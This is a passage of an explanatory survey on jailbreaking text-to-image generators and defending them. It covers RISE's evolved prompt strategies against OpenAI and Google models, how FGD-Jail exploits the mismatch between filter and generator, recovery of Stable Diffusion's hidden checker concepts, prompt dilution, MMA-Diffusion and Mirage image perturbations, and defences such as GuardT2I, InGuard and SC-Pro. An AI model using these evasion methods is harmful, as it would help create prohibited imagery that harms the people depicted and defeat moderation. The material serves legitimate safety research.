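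Earlier attacks succeeded less often under this judge. When the team ran RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 with NudeNet as its reward, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successful, but Gemini flagged only three violations in 990 calls. Training RPG-RT on the better judge raised its rate from 0.3% to only 1.7% of images. Its successful prompts mostly recombined pieces of the human-written prompts it had started from, and simpler starting prompts produced no successes. SneakyPrompt and MacPrompt also scored 0% on DALL·E 3, although Ye and colleagues had reported 65% for MacPrompt.

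The original reports may still have been right despite these retests. OpenAI may have since blocked the old prompts, and Kharlapenko and colleagues call their reproductions "best effort". They had to rebuild Xu and colleagues' method from its published description. But the retests are better evidence than the original numbers of what these attacks can do to a service in 2026.

### RISE: evolving strategies

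The team concluded that programs that repeatedly edit one prompt at a time fail on well-defended services because successes are too rare to show which edits help. RISE therefore searches over strategies, which are written instructions for turning any scene into prompts. A person supplies only the criterion for a violation and three to five one-sentence descriptions of scenes.

The prompt-writing model turns each strategy into several prompts. The target makes three images per prompt, Gemini scores them, and the prompt keeps its best score. A strategy's score, F, is the average of its three best prompts, which favours strategies that seldom succeed but score high when they do. Suppose one strategy gives twenty prompts, of which two score 0.8 and the rest are blocked and score 0, while another gives twenty tame prompts that each score 0.1. The first strategy has a lower average over all its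 prompts (0.08 against 0.10) but a much higher F (0.53 against 0.10).

A language model then rewrites the better strategies, after seeing their recent prompts, the scores and Gemini's reasons. RISE chooses which strategy to rewrite with a weight:

w = σ(λ(F − median F)) × 1 / (1 + n)

σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, λ sets how strongly high scores count, and n is the number of times RISE has already picked the strategy. A median strategy starts with a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 after four picks, so the search shifts toward strategies it has used less. Sixteen populations evolve in parallel, occasionally exchange strategies, and share a summary of what has worked.

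The team tested these parts on an open generator protected by OpenAI's moderation tools. The full search succeeded with 2.87% of prompts. Scoring strategies by the ordinary average cut this to 0.92%, and stopping the exchange between populations cut it to 0.56%. Using the same method to evolve individual prompts instead of strategies lowered success several-fold, which is the most direct evidence that searching over strategies helps.

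After sending a service 2,500 image requests, RISE freezes its five best strategies and divides another 1,500 requests among them, favouring whichever is doing best.

### Results on OpenAI and Google models

The main targets were DALL·E 3 from 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 from 2026. The table shows the share of prompts that produced at least one violation in three images. For nudity, the rates come from the frozen strategies, and people confirmed each success. For the other categories, the team mostly multiplied the rate based on Gemini's flags by the share of those flags that people upheld in a sample.

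| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The newer models were easier to break only for self-injury and graphic violence. For nudity, the newest OpenAI model was the hardest of the three to break, and for hate and suicide, DALL·E 3 had the highest rate, though sometimes by very little. The gap on self-injury is too large to be noise. The team used a different prompt writer for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, but only because the usual one had found too few violations there, so the switch probably didn't create the gap. The newer models' better drawing may explain part of it. Whether a picture counts as violent can depend on whether a red liquid looks like blood, and an older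 generator may not draw it convincingly even when its filters let the prompt through.

Each success also took many requests. If each prompt used three requests, the whole nudity search on GPT-Image-2 yielded roughly 29 successful prompts from 4,000 requests, or one per 140. The rate on DALL·E 3 was about one per 36. Account monitoring could catch thousands of suspicious requests from one customer. But the team found that strategies often carry over to new scenes and can speed up a search on another service, so a later attacker might need fewer requests.

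White Circle sells safeguards for AI systems, so it benefits when other companies' safeguards look weak. Its own staff rated the images, and their agreement was moderate for nudity (0.46 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and weaker for the other four categories on DALL·E 3 (0.24 to 0.38). The company is withholding the strategies, the final prompts and the unsafe images, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the reported successes.

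Commercial interest doesn't seem to have influenced the results much. On DALL·E 3, Gemini's ratings put the frozen strategies' success rate on nudity at 24.4%, but the team reported the 13.3% that people confirmed as its main result, even though the larger number would have been more alarming to customers. Commercial interest probably matters more in the comparison with rival methods, because the team had more reason to tune RISE carefully than the other methods. The nudity rates look fairly solid, but the other categories have looser definitions, and the results in four cells come from one person's ratings.

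Kharlapenko and colleagues say that they coordinate with affected vendors before publication, but they report no answer from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's system cards address the findings only indirectly. They list much the same layers of checks for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, and OpenAI says that it kept the same foundations for Images 2.5 and added safeguards for new risks. RISE's published results do not cover Images 2.5. White Circle tested GPT-Image-2 through OpenAI's developer interface at its default moderation setting, so its rates may not apply to ChatGPT, where a chat model can refuse first.

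## Why checking the prompt cannot fully control the picture

Better prompt filters help against these attacks, but they don't solve the whole problem. They check only the text of the prompt, while the harm usually comes from the picture or from what someone does with it.

### One text, two networks

The filter and the generator usually process the prompt with different networks, trained for different jobs. For example, in *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained a filter on about 250,000 texts, including image captions, descriptions of film scenes from IMDb's parental guides, and Wikipedia comments that people had rated for toxicity. The labels recorded whether a text was offensive or explicit, not what any generator produced from it.

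Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call the resulting mismatch the filter-generator discrepancy. Let x be a prohibited prompt, c a forbidden concept in it, and x′ a disguised version. If A measures how recognisable the concept is to a given network, the attacker wants

A_filter(x′, c) ≪ A_filter(x, c) and A_generator(x′, c) ≈ A_generator(x, c)

Nobody outside a closed service can measure A directly, so the team estimated it with public models, looking for mismatches in the tokenizers and in how the models handle whole sentences. Some filters use BERT, an older language model whose tokenizer replaces any word it cannot split into known fragments with a single "unknown" marker. CLIP's tokenizer always keeps the fragments, so a word that reaches the filter only as "unknown" can still steer the generator. At the sentence level, a large language model takes account of negation, while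 CLIP mostly responds to which words are present, as Villa and colleagues saw when DALL·E 3 drew a person the prompt had ruled out.

The FGD-Jail attack keeps only the alterations that exploit one of these mismatches and uses automated search to combine them. It sends nothing to the target service until the prompt is finished, so the service has no failed attempts to detect.

The attack's main test used 150 prohibited prompts, two filters and three versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, 29.2% of prompts produced at least one prohibited picture out of four according to one automated detector, and 33.3% according to another. The strongest earlier attack's success rate was about 8 or 12 percentage points lower, depending on the detector. A small classifier let through 75.33% of the prompts, while ShieldGemma, a Google filter built on a large language model, let through 49.33%.

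Getting past the filter did not guarantee a prohibited picture. The older Divide-and-Conquer attack got past ShieldGemma 59.33% of the time, more often than FGD-Jail. But on Stable Diffusion 1.5, only 13% to 17% of its prompts produced a prohibited picture, compared with about 32% for FGD-Jail. Its disguise had also removed much of what the generator needed to make the picture.

FGD-Jail's prompts also worked on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which it never queried during the search. There, 93.33% of the prompts produced an image, and 26.67% or 40.00% produced a prohibited image within four tries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages fit a sample of 45 prompts, so the lead over the best earlier attack is two or three prompts. The earlier attacks also got images from 78% to 100% of their prompts. No person confirmed the labels, whereas White Circle's staff had checked RISE's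 much lower nudity rate on the same model.

### Pictures contain more than their prompts

A developer could remove much of this mismatch by giving the filter and the generator the same text encoder. The prompt would still leave most of the picture unspecified, and the random starting noise and the patterns learned in training would determine the rest.

Generators can also draw things that a correct reading of the prompt excludes. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) wrote 17 prompts that each contained an ambiguous word and had DALL·E 2 make 12 images from each. About 80% of the images showed both meanings of the word. For a prompt about a bat flying over a baseball stadium, 11 of the 12 images included both the animal and a wooden bat.

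Properties also leaked between objects. Prompts for a fish and a gold ingot always produced a golden fish, and prompts without the word "gold" never did. Even without the word "crane" in the prompt, a description of a long-legged, long-necked bird beside a construction site produced construction cranes as well as the bird.

A filter that interpreted such an ambiguous sentence correctly would find only the innocent meaning, but the generator would draw the other meaning too. Rassin and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens with prohibited content, because they used harmless subjects and chose prompts to provoke the effect. It rarely occurred when the wording was specific, and the version of Stable Diffusion available at the time showed it less often. Newer generators use much larger text encoders, so the 80% figure probably doesn't apply to them.

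More direct evidence comes from I2P, a public set of about 4,700 handwritten prompts. According to *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), these prompts lead generators to unsafe images while avoiding explicit keywords. In *InGuard*, a study from Alibaba, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the sexual prompts through five recent open-weight generators with no safeguards. Between 3% and 16% of those prompts produced pornographic pictures, depending on the generator.

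The Alibaba team also had a vision-language model write prompts describing real pornographic images. The same prompts produced pornography 31% of the time on one generator and 77% on another, so a filter that looks only at the text can at best estimate the odds, which change with the generator. An automated judge also flagged up to 3.2% of the pictures made from harmless prompts in some categories, although some of those flags may be the judge's mistakes.

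### Facts that are not in the text

A user might ask for a picture of Anna Keller being arrested outside her house. Anna Keller could be the heroine of the user's novel or a neighbour the user wants to humiliate. The prompt and its embeddings are identical in both cases, so a filter that has only the prompt must treat them alike, however capable it is. Nor can such a filter determine whether a real person has consented to the picture.

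Copyright raises a similar problem. In InGuard's benchmark, Elsa and SpongeBob are controlled characters, while Luffy, who is also under copyright, is allowed. That distinction can't be inferred from any text, so the developer has to supply it as a policy.

GuardT2I, a filter meant to uncover disguised prompts, failed to block a prompt that led to a fake news picture of Donald Trump. Its developers suggested adding his name to the filter's list of blocked words, but that would also block satire and ordinary news illustrations. To do better, a service needs information from outside the prompt, such as a record of the person's consent.

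### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two groups of computer scientists have argued that filtering has some mathematical limits. Both wrote about language models, and their assumptions only partly hold for image generators.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, began with Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter therefore cannot always tell whether a piece of code is malware. They conceded that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. It matters even less for a diffusion model, which always stops after a fixed number of steps, so anyone can find out what a prompt produces from given starting noise by running the model and looking at the picture.

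One theorem concerns filters that check a model's outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that the filter does not know which one. It also counts a text as forbidden if the user can turn it back into a forbidden text. Suppose the filter permits text z and forbids text y. Some cipher turns y into z, so the model might have produced z by encrypting y, and the filter must forbid z too. The same argument applies to every permitted text, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

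These assumptions suit a chat model that can run code. A diffusion model cannot apply an arbitrary cipher to its pixels, and a picture usually does harm because people recognise what it shows. A simpler argument in the same paper applies better to images. A user can request permitted pieces separately and assemble the forbidden whole, as with ransomware made from individually harmless functions. With pictures, the user could do this in ordinary photo-editing software, where no filter runs. The revised version, *Position* (2024), calls for new approaches that borrow from computer security, such as access controls.

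Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result about prompts. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. The setter multiplies two secret primes to get n, picks a number r, and asks for the result of squaring r over and over, t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

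With the primes 7 and 11, n is 77, and squaring 2 ten times gives 16 modulo 77. The setter can use the primes to shrink the exponent. 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10, and 2⁴ is 16. With very large primes and a huge number of squarings, the setter still finishes quickly. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help.

A language model that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose each next word. An attacker can replace those numbers with a harmful instruction locked inside a puzzle, and the resulting prompt still looks innocent. A model designed to decode such prompts recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

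The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has no access to the model's weights. It proves only that some models defeat every such filter, and the team admits that the model it constructs "may exhibit contrived behavior". An ordinary image generator would not behave this way, because its text encoder processes the prompt once and cannot carry out a long calculation.

The gap in computing power matters more when a reasoning model prepares the prompt, as in ChatGPT's thinking mode. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the team tested Meta's Llama Guard 2 filter on 1,097 jailbreak prompts for chat models. The filter let through 34% of them, and 66% to 88% after the team encoded them in simple ways that a larger model can decode.

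### Filters that use the generator's embeddings

Ball and colleagues' theorem does not cover filters with access to the generator's internals, and a service that runs its own generator can build such a filter. One example, GuardT2I, translates the prompt's embedding back into words. Its developers trained a language model on 10 million captions to reconstruct each caption from the vectors that Stable Diffusion's text encoder produced. The reconstruction of an ordinary prompt nearly matches what the user typed, while the reconstruction of a disguised prompt tends to name the hidden subject. GuardT2I blocks a prompt if the reconstruction contains a word on its blocklist or differs too much from the original.

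With the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks, GuardT2I wrongly flagged 19% of normal prompts on average across six collections of attack prompts, compared with 28% for OpenAI's Moderation API. GuardT2I's rate was below 7% when the attacks were the machine-made prompts of SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, but 35% when they were the full I2P set. I2P prompts are mostly ordinary language, so their reconstructions probably resemble the originals and leave little difference to detect.

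The team also attacked GuardT2I with full knowledge of how it worked. Pushing harder to pass the filter raised the pass rate from 33% to 71%, but the share of passing prompts that produced explicit images fell from 36% to 13%. The best compromise succeeded with 16% of prompts, or 24% with twice the computation. Using the generator's own embeddings in the filter therefore reduces the discrepancy but does not eliminate it.

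InGuard runs a small classifier on the same kind of embeddings. It wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, depending on the generator, while two separate text classifiers flagged 8.0% and 13.1%. InGuard blocks the worst prompts. For less severe ones, it alters the embeddings to remove the forbidden concept, so the user gets a safe picture instead of a refusal. *SafeGuider* and POSI have the same aim. POSI trains a small language model to rewrite harmful prompts, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024).

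When InGuard flagged a prompt that would have produced an unsafe picture, its alterations made the picture safe in 30% to 68% of cases, depending on the generator. The other pictures stayed unsafe even though InGuard had flagged the prompt, so it also checks the image partway through denoising. Its developers left robustness to adversarial rewriting for future work.

### The cost to harmless requests

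A service can catch more attacks by lowering the filter's threshold, but this also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 prompts are attacks. At the setting that catches 95% of them, GuardT2I would stop 475 attacks. At its average error rate, it would also block about 19,000 normal prompts, or 40 for every attack stopped.

How often safeguards interfere with harmless requests depends on the test. In Alibaba's benchmark, a conventional pair of text and image classifiers blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests. InGuard blocked or noticeably changed 2.6% to 4.5% and was about as safe. The benchmark deliberately includes harmless prompts close to the forbidden categories, so ordinary users would probably see fewer errors.

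Adding filters to make up for the weakness of each can also stop more harmless requests, judging by figures for chat models. *PGuard* (2026) stopped 3.69% to 5.05% of ordinary harmless text requests on average. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts written to match harmful ones. An undefended model failed to answer 8% of them, which rose to 26% with one guard model and 56% with six other safeguards combined.

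A prompt filter is still worth having. GuardT2I took about 0.06 seconds to check a prompt, while Stable Diffusion took about 18 seconds to make the image, so a filter can stop blunt requests before the service does much computation. El Khader and colleagues point out that a text filter also extends easily to video. A filter can enforce rules about the words themselves, such as a ban on naming real people, and it forces attackers to disguise their requests, which often spoils the picture. But it cannot guarantee what the picture will show, because some prohibited requests will get through at any threshold that ordinary users would tolerate. The service has to catch those by checking the picture.

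## Checks on the finished image and how they fail

A safety checker inspects the generated picture, so disguising the prompt, for example with a made-up word, doesn't fool it directly. But the checker is a trained network that can make mistakes, and attackers can look for prohibited pictures that it scores as harmless. Researchers know most about the checker that ships with Stable Diffusion, because its code is public.

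### Inside the Stable Diffusion checker

The developers of Stable Diffusion released the checker in 2022 without documenting it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it does. The checker runs the finished picture through CLIP's image encoder, which gives an embedding of 768 numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and 17 stored vectors, each the CLIP embedding of a forbidden word or short phrase. Each vector has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

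These thresholds are low on a scale that goes up to 1 because even a well-matched picture and text have a fairly low similarity in CLIP. In SneakyPrompt's tests, for example, the unfiltered pictures averaged about 0.3.

The program also compares the picture with three "special care" vectors. If the picture is close enough to any of them, the program lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which makes the check stricter. For example, using invented similarity scores, a picture that scores 0.185 against a concept with a threshold of 0.19 would normally pass. If it also scores 0.21 against a special-care vector with a threshold of 0.20, the concept's threshold drops to 0.18 and the program blocks the picture.

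The code also lets whoever runs the checker lower the thresholds further. According to a comment in Hugging Face's *safety checker*, a public copy of the code, this makes the filter stronger but more likely to block harmless images.

The developers published the 20 vectors but not the words behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit language. CLIP always gives the same text the same embedding, so the team could recover the words by guessing, as in a dictionary attack on stolen passwords. They ran a list of common English words, offensive terms, body parts and forum names through the same encoder and looked for exact matches with the stored vectors. This took about a minute on one graphics processor and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. Close guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. The team later learned of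 an obscure public file that listed the concepts in plain words, which confirmed the result.

All 17 concepts were sexual. The special-care vectors represented depictions of children, so they only made the check for sexual content stricter. The checker did not cover violence, and it did not block the violent and gory pictures the team requested.

### Prompt dilution and false alarms

The checker also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to block. Rando and colleagues found that adding unrelated detail to a scene often got an explicit picture through, a technique they called prompt dilution. Images from one prompt that put the explicit subject inside a larger street scene passed about half the time.

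Dilution works because the checker compares a single embedding of the whole picture with each forbidden concept. In a simplified example, an explicit picture has a similarity of 0.24 to a forbidden concept. If added scenery contributes as much to the embedding as the explicit subject does, in a direction unrelated to both the subject and the concept, the similarity falls by a factor of √2, to 0.17. That is below all 17 thresholds, although the explicit part of the picture hasn't changed.

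The checker also blocked harmless pictures. A prompt for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit triggered it in 8 of 15 attempts, but the same prompt with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" never did. Pictures of Trump lie close to one of the forbidden concepts in CLIP's space. The checker blocked some abstract images for the same reason.

Anyone who downloads the generator can delete the checker, so these failures matter mainly to websites and apps that rely on it to protect their users.

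### What other checkers miss

Developers can also use whole-image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort pictures into safe and unsafe. Body-part detectors such as NudeNet search for exposed regions, so they respond to local detail. Multimodal language models can apply a written policy to a picture, which lets a developer change the rules without training a new classifier.

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight checkers on about 10,000 images, some photographs from the web and some AI-generated, which three of the researchers had labelled by hand. They compared the checkers by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the checker flags):

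F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the scores of six of the eight checkers on three of the study's eleven categories. A score of 1 is perfect, and a dash means the checker doesn't cover the category.

| Checker | Type | Sexual | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | CLIP comparison with fixed concepts | 0.785 | – | – |
| NudeNet | Body-part detector | 0.624 | – | – |
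| NSFW_Detector | Classifier of CLIP embeddings | 0.738 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | Classifier of CLIP embeddings, one per category | 0.757 | 0.426 | 0.292 |
| Q16 | CLIP comparison with two learned vectors | – | 0.648 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4V | Multimodal language model | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.423 |

Gaps in coverage are probably the most serious problem for a service that relies on one small checker. A common remedy was to run Q16 and NudeNet together and block any image that either flagged. That pair scored 0.665 on the categories it covered.

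Hateful images were hard for every checker. Q16 missed 31% of them. GPT-4V missed 14% but flagged 43% of the safe images in that category. There were 58 hateful images that both missed, including some with neo-Nazi tattoos. Detecting hateful images requires interpreting what a symbol means and how the picture uses it, which is harder than recognising nudity.

The Stable Diffusion checker also did worse on AI-generated sexual images than on real ones, scoring 0.727 and 0.833 respectively. Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the missed AI-generated pictures showed unsafe content in a painted style or as a grid of smaller pictures. To test whether style and layout explained the misses, they made painted and grid versions of correctly flagged photographs. Detection generally fell as the style grew stronger and the grid finer. The test used only 17 original photographs, so it supports the explanation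 but doesn't show how large the effect is. The team also noted that people disagree about whether unsafe content in an artistic style is still unsafe. Its labels ignored style, so a service's rules might permit some of the images counted as misses.

GPT-4V had the highest overall score in *UnsafeBench*, 0.709, but it cost about $20 and took 50 minutes to check 1,000 images. Its score also ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the instructions. Newer models have made this approach much more practical. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught far more nudity than NudeNet in White Circle's tests, and OpenAI now checks its outputs with a reasoning model. The scores in *UnsafeBench* are therefore dated, but the small checkers in its table still appear in many experiments, both as defences and as judges of whether an attack worked.

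### MMA-Diffusion

The attacks so far change the words of the prompt. Many generators also accept uploaded images, so an attacker can target the checker through those too. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches.

The text part targets the prompt filter. It searches for a string of word fragments whose embedding matches that of a prohibited prompt, without using any fragment on a list of sensitive words. The search uses the weights of a public text encoder to calculate which replacements improve the match most. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose encoder the attack used, ASR-4 averaged 83% across three automated judges. The same strings reached 74% on Stable Diffusion XL, which has different text encoders.

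The team also sent the strings to two commercial services, Midjourney and Leonardo.Ai. With ten strings per request, at least one succeeded for 83% of 30 requests on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai. Success varied widely by topic. For sexual content, only about 4% of individual strings succeeded on Midjourney, compared with 38% on Leonardo.Ai. Requests for real politicians often failed because the search had excluded their names, and a string meant to produce Joe Biden tended to produce Barack Obama. These results are from 2023, and in later tests text classifiers blocked more than 90% of MMA-Diffusion's strings.

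The image part of the attack targets the safety checker. It uses Stable Diffusion's editing mode, in which the user uploads a picture, marks a region and describes what should replace it. The attack changes the uploaded picture too slightly for a person to notice. It finds these changes by working backwards through the generator and the checker to identify which pixel changes would bring the edited result below the checker's thresholds. Each round targets only the concepts whose thresholds the result still exceeds, which keeps the rest of the picture close to what the attacker asked for.

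This attack requires the checker's stored vectors and thresholds, as well as the generator's weights. With that access, ASR-4 against Stable Diffusion's own checker was 88.5% on about 60 pictures, with six people judging whether the results were prohibited. The same altered pictures did worse against two other checkers, with an ASR-4 of 30.9% for MultiHeaded and 20.0% for Q16, so keeping the checker private seems to give services some protection.

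### Mirage

In *Mirage* (October 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tried to do without that access. Their attack also hides its target in small changes to a harmless picture, but it uses only public CLIP models and the attacked service's responses. The text prompt stays the same.

The attacker chooses a description or a reference picture as the target. The program then adjusts the harmless picture so that its embedding in the public model moves towards the target and away from a list of commonly forbidden concepts, which Rando and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion.

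Moving away from the forbidden concepts in one model can help against a different one. The team argues that this is because well-trained networks organise meaning in similar ways. Two networks may use different numbers for the same picture, but both tend to place nude figures near other nude figures and far from landscapes. A shift away from nudity in the public model should therefore produce a picture that the unknown checker is also less likely to classify as nudity. When that isn't enough, the program makes small random changes to the uploaded picture and tries again, up to 20 queries in total.

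The team tested three generators, each with three checkers: Stable Diffusion's own, Falconsai's image classifier, and NudeNet. The targets were 100 of the most toxic descriptions in the I2P prompt set and 200 explicit or offensive pictures. An attempt succeeded if the generated picture passed the checker and its CLIP similarity to the target was high enough.

| Generator | Target | Stable Diffusion's checker | Falconsai classifier | NudeNet |
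|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Text | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Text | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Text | 51% | 63% | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Picture | 79.5% | 18% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Picture | 98% | 28% | 97% |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | Picture | 64% | 81.5% | 82% |

Successful Mirage attacks took between one and about nine queries on average. On the same text targets and Stable Diffusion 1.5, SneakyPrompt succeeded 26% to 51% of the time and needed 36 to 40 queries. SneakyPrompt also made the prompts easier to detect by raising their average perplexity from about 857 to 2,070. Mirage doesn't change the prompts, so a perplexity check wouldn't reveal the attack.

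The evidence that meaning transfers between checkers is weaker than the headline rates suggest. Shi and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the attack's parts one at a time. For text targets, moving away from forbidden concepts raised success from 40% to 58% against Stable Diffusion's checker, from 18% to 38% against the Falconsai classifier and from 12% to 34% against NudeNet, which fits the theory. For picture targets it had almost no effect, and success stayed below 8% against every checker until the program could make repeated queries. Some of the gain from querying may also be luck, because if the generator drew new starting noise for each try, some pictures would have passed without any change to the upload.

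The measure of success is also weak, because nobody checked whether the pictures that passed were actually prohibited. A picture can resemble an explicit target in CLIP's space and still be mild enough that the checker was right to allow it. The Falconsai classifier's results on picture targets may partly reflect a stricter standard for what counts as explicit, but its poor result on Kandinsky shows that it isn't reliably robust either.

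Shi and colleagues didn't attack any commercial service, and they say a good public substitute is harder to find when a company hides which encoder it uses. The company can also count blocked pictures, and 20 from one account should attract attention. Mirage still weakens the assumption that a private checker is safe from attacks through images, at least when the generator uses a well-known type of encoder.

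A month later, *AnyBreak* (2026) described a variant that steers the generated image away from the embeddings of prohibited pictures rather than those of prohibited words, and reported that it evades Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

### Testing whether a verdict is stable

Attacks that search for a narrow gap in a checker may stop working if something small changes. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-Pro*, built a defence on this. For each request, the program makes 16 images, one from the original input and the others from slightly altered versions of it. It can alter the prompt's embedding, the starting noise or the embedding of an uploaded picture. An ordinary checker then examines all 16, and the program computes

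S = (number of images the checker passes) / 16

It allows the request only if S is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 13/16, for example, a request with 15 safe verdicts would pass and one with 12 would not, even if the original image was judged safe.

The table shows how often each kind of prompt got past Stable Diffusion's checker on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without SC-Pro.

| Prompts | Checker alone | With SC-Pro |
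|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 67.3% | 18.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion (text part) | 30.3% | 2.8% |
| I2P, written by people | 48.7% | 12.3% |
| Harmless | 98.7% | 88.7% |

The improvement on the human-written prompts, which nobody had tuned to a narrow gap, probably has a simpler cause. Making 16 images gives the checker more chances to catch an explicit result.

The defence also blocked about 11% of harmless requests, up from about 1%, which would be a serious problem for a large service. Pairing SC-Pro with the MultiHeaded checker blocked only 2.5% of harmless requests, but SneakyPrompt then got through 38.7% of the time. SC-Pro helped less on Stable Diffusion XL, where SneakyPrompt still got through 45.5% of the time with Stable Diffusion's checker.

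Park and colleagues' defence makes 16 images for every request, which took about 65 seconds. A faster generator that makes an image in one step cut this to 2.5 seconds. SneakyPrompt then passed 32.5% of the time, but the human-written prompts passed 54.8% of the time, more often than with the checker alone. The fast generator doesn't always draw what the full one draws, so a safe verdict on its images can be wrong. Park and colleagues also tried adding noise to the finished picture, which needs no extra generation. That let SneakyPrompt through 37% of the time, about twice as often as the full method.

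A fair test has to let the attacker prepare for the defence. When the team adapted SneakyPrompt to search for prompts that survive small changes, its pass rate against SC-Pro rose from about 18–23% to 38–60%. Finding 200 prompts took seven days on one graphics processor. SC-Pro makes this attack slower and less reliable, but it doesn't stop a patient attacker. The equivalent attack on uploaded pictures mostly failed because the search had trouble finding any solution.

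SC-Pro might work well against Mirage. Mirage stops querying as soon as a picture gets past the checker, so that picture could lie close to the checker's decision boundary. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking parts of the picture

Rando and colleagues proposed countering prompt dilution by dividing the picture into its components and checking each one separately. The explicit part of a street scene would then get its own embedding, which the surrounding buildings couldn't dilute. The same approach should help with the grids that defeated classifiers in *UnsafeBench*. The team presented the idea as an open question and didn't test it.

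Checking an image region by region causes more false alarms, because the checker can be wrong about each region. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless regions, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 8.6% of harmless pictures with nine regions. Checking regions separately would also miss harms that come only from their combination. For example, a face and a prison cell are each harmless, but together they can falsely show a real person under arrest. A service would need to check both the individual regions and the whole image.

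### Checking before the picture is finished

A checker can also run while the generator is still removing noise. At any step, the program can reverse the noise-mixing formula from training to estimate the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Early estimates are blurry, but they often show the general content. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) explains that the early steps fix most of the picture's character, so even changing the prompt later has little effect. *Wukong* therefore uses the generator's internal state in those steps, while *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) uses the predicted noise. Both methods can stop an unsafe image before it is finished, and disguised prompts are less of a problem for them than for a prompt filter because they respond to what the generator is drawing.

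Each of these detectors depends on the design of one generator, but a service may run several. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a simple linear formula to convert each generator's compressed grid into a small, rough picture. A single classifier then examines the rough pictures from every generator. The team trained the classifier first on nearly finished pictures, then gradually on noisier ones. A new generator needs only its own conversion formula, which took as few as 100 example images to fit.

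FlowGuard checked unfinished images at step 20 of 50. Its F1 scores were 0.86 to 0.90 on five generators seen in training and 0.74 to 0.88 on four unseen ones. On two of the unseen generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it missed about a third of the unsafe images. The abstract reports an improvement of more than 30% over existing detectors. However, the team ran those detectors on the same noisy previews, which they weren't designed for, so the comparison doesn't show that FlowGuard beats an ordinary check on the finished image.

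Stopping at step 20 would save 60% of the denoising work on a blocked image but none on a harmless one. The service would still need a final check to catch what the early one missed.

Developers can further reduce the computation needed for the early check by training a small network to imitate a slower checker. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained such a network on the combined scores of NudeNet and OpenAI's Moderation API, then used it to train a generator to avoid unsafe pictures. A network trained this way will probably also copy the mistakes of the checkers it imitates.

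Stopping generation early also makes refusals faster, so an attacker could tell roughly when the check flagged the image. The service could prevent this by delaying refusals, as Villa and colleagues proposed for DALL·E 3.

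## Image editing, inpainting and image-to-image generation

Many generators accept an uploaded picture as well as a prompt, so users can restyle a photograph, change its background or move a character into a new scene. The upload can influence the result as strongly as the prompt does, but a prompt filter doesn't check it.

### How an uploaded picture steers generation

The simplest method mixes noise into the uploaded picture with the same formula as in training, then starts denoising from there instead of from pure noise. If it starts at a step where aₜ is 0.25, the starting grid is 0.5 times the upload's values plus about 0.87 times the noise, because √0.25 is 0.5 and √0.75 is about 0.87. The layout and large shapes survive, and the generator redraws the details. If the upload already shows a prohibited scene, the prompt doesn't have to mention it.

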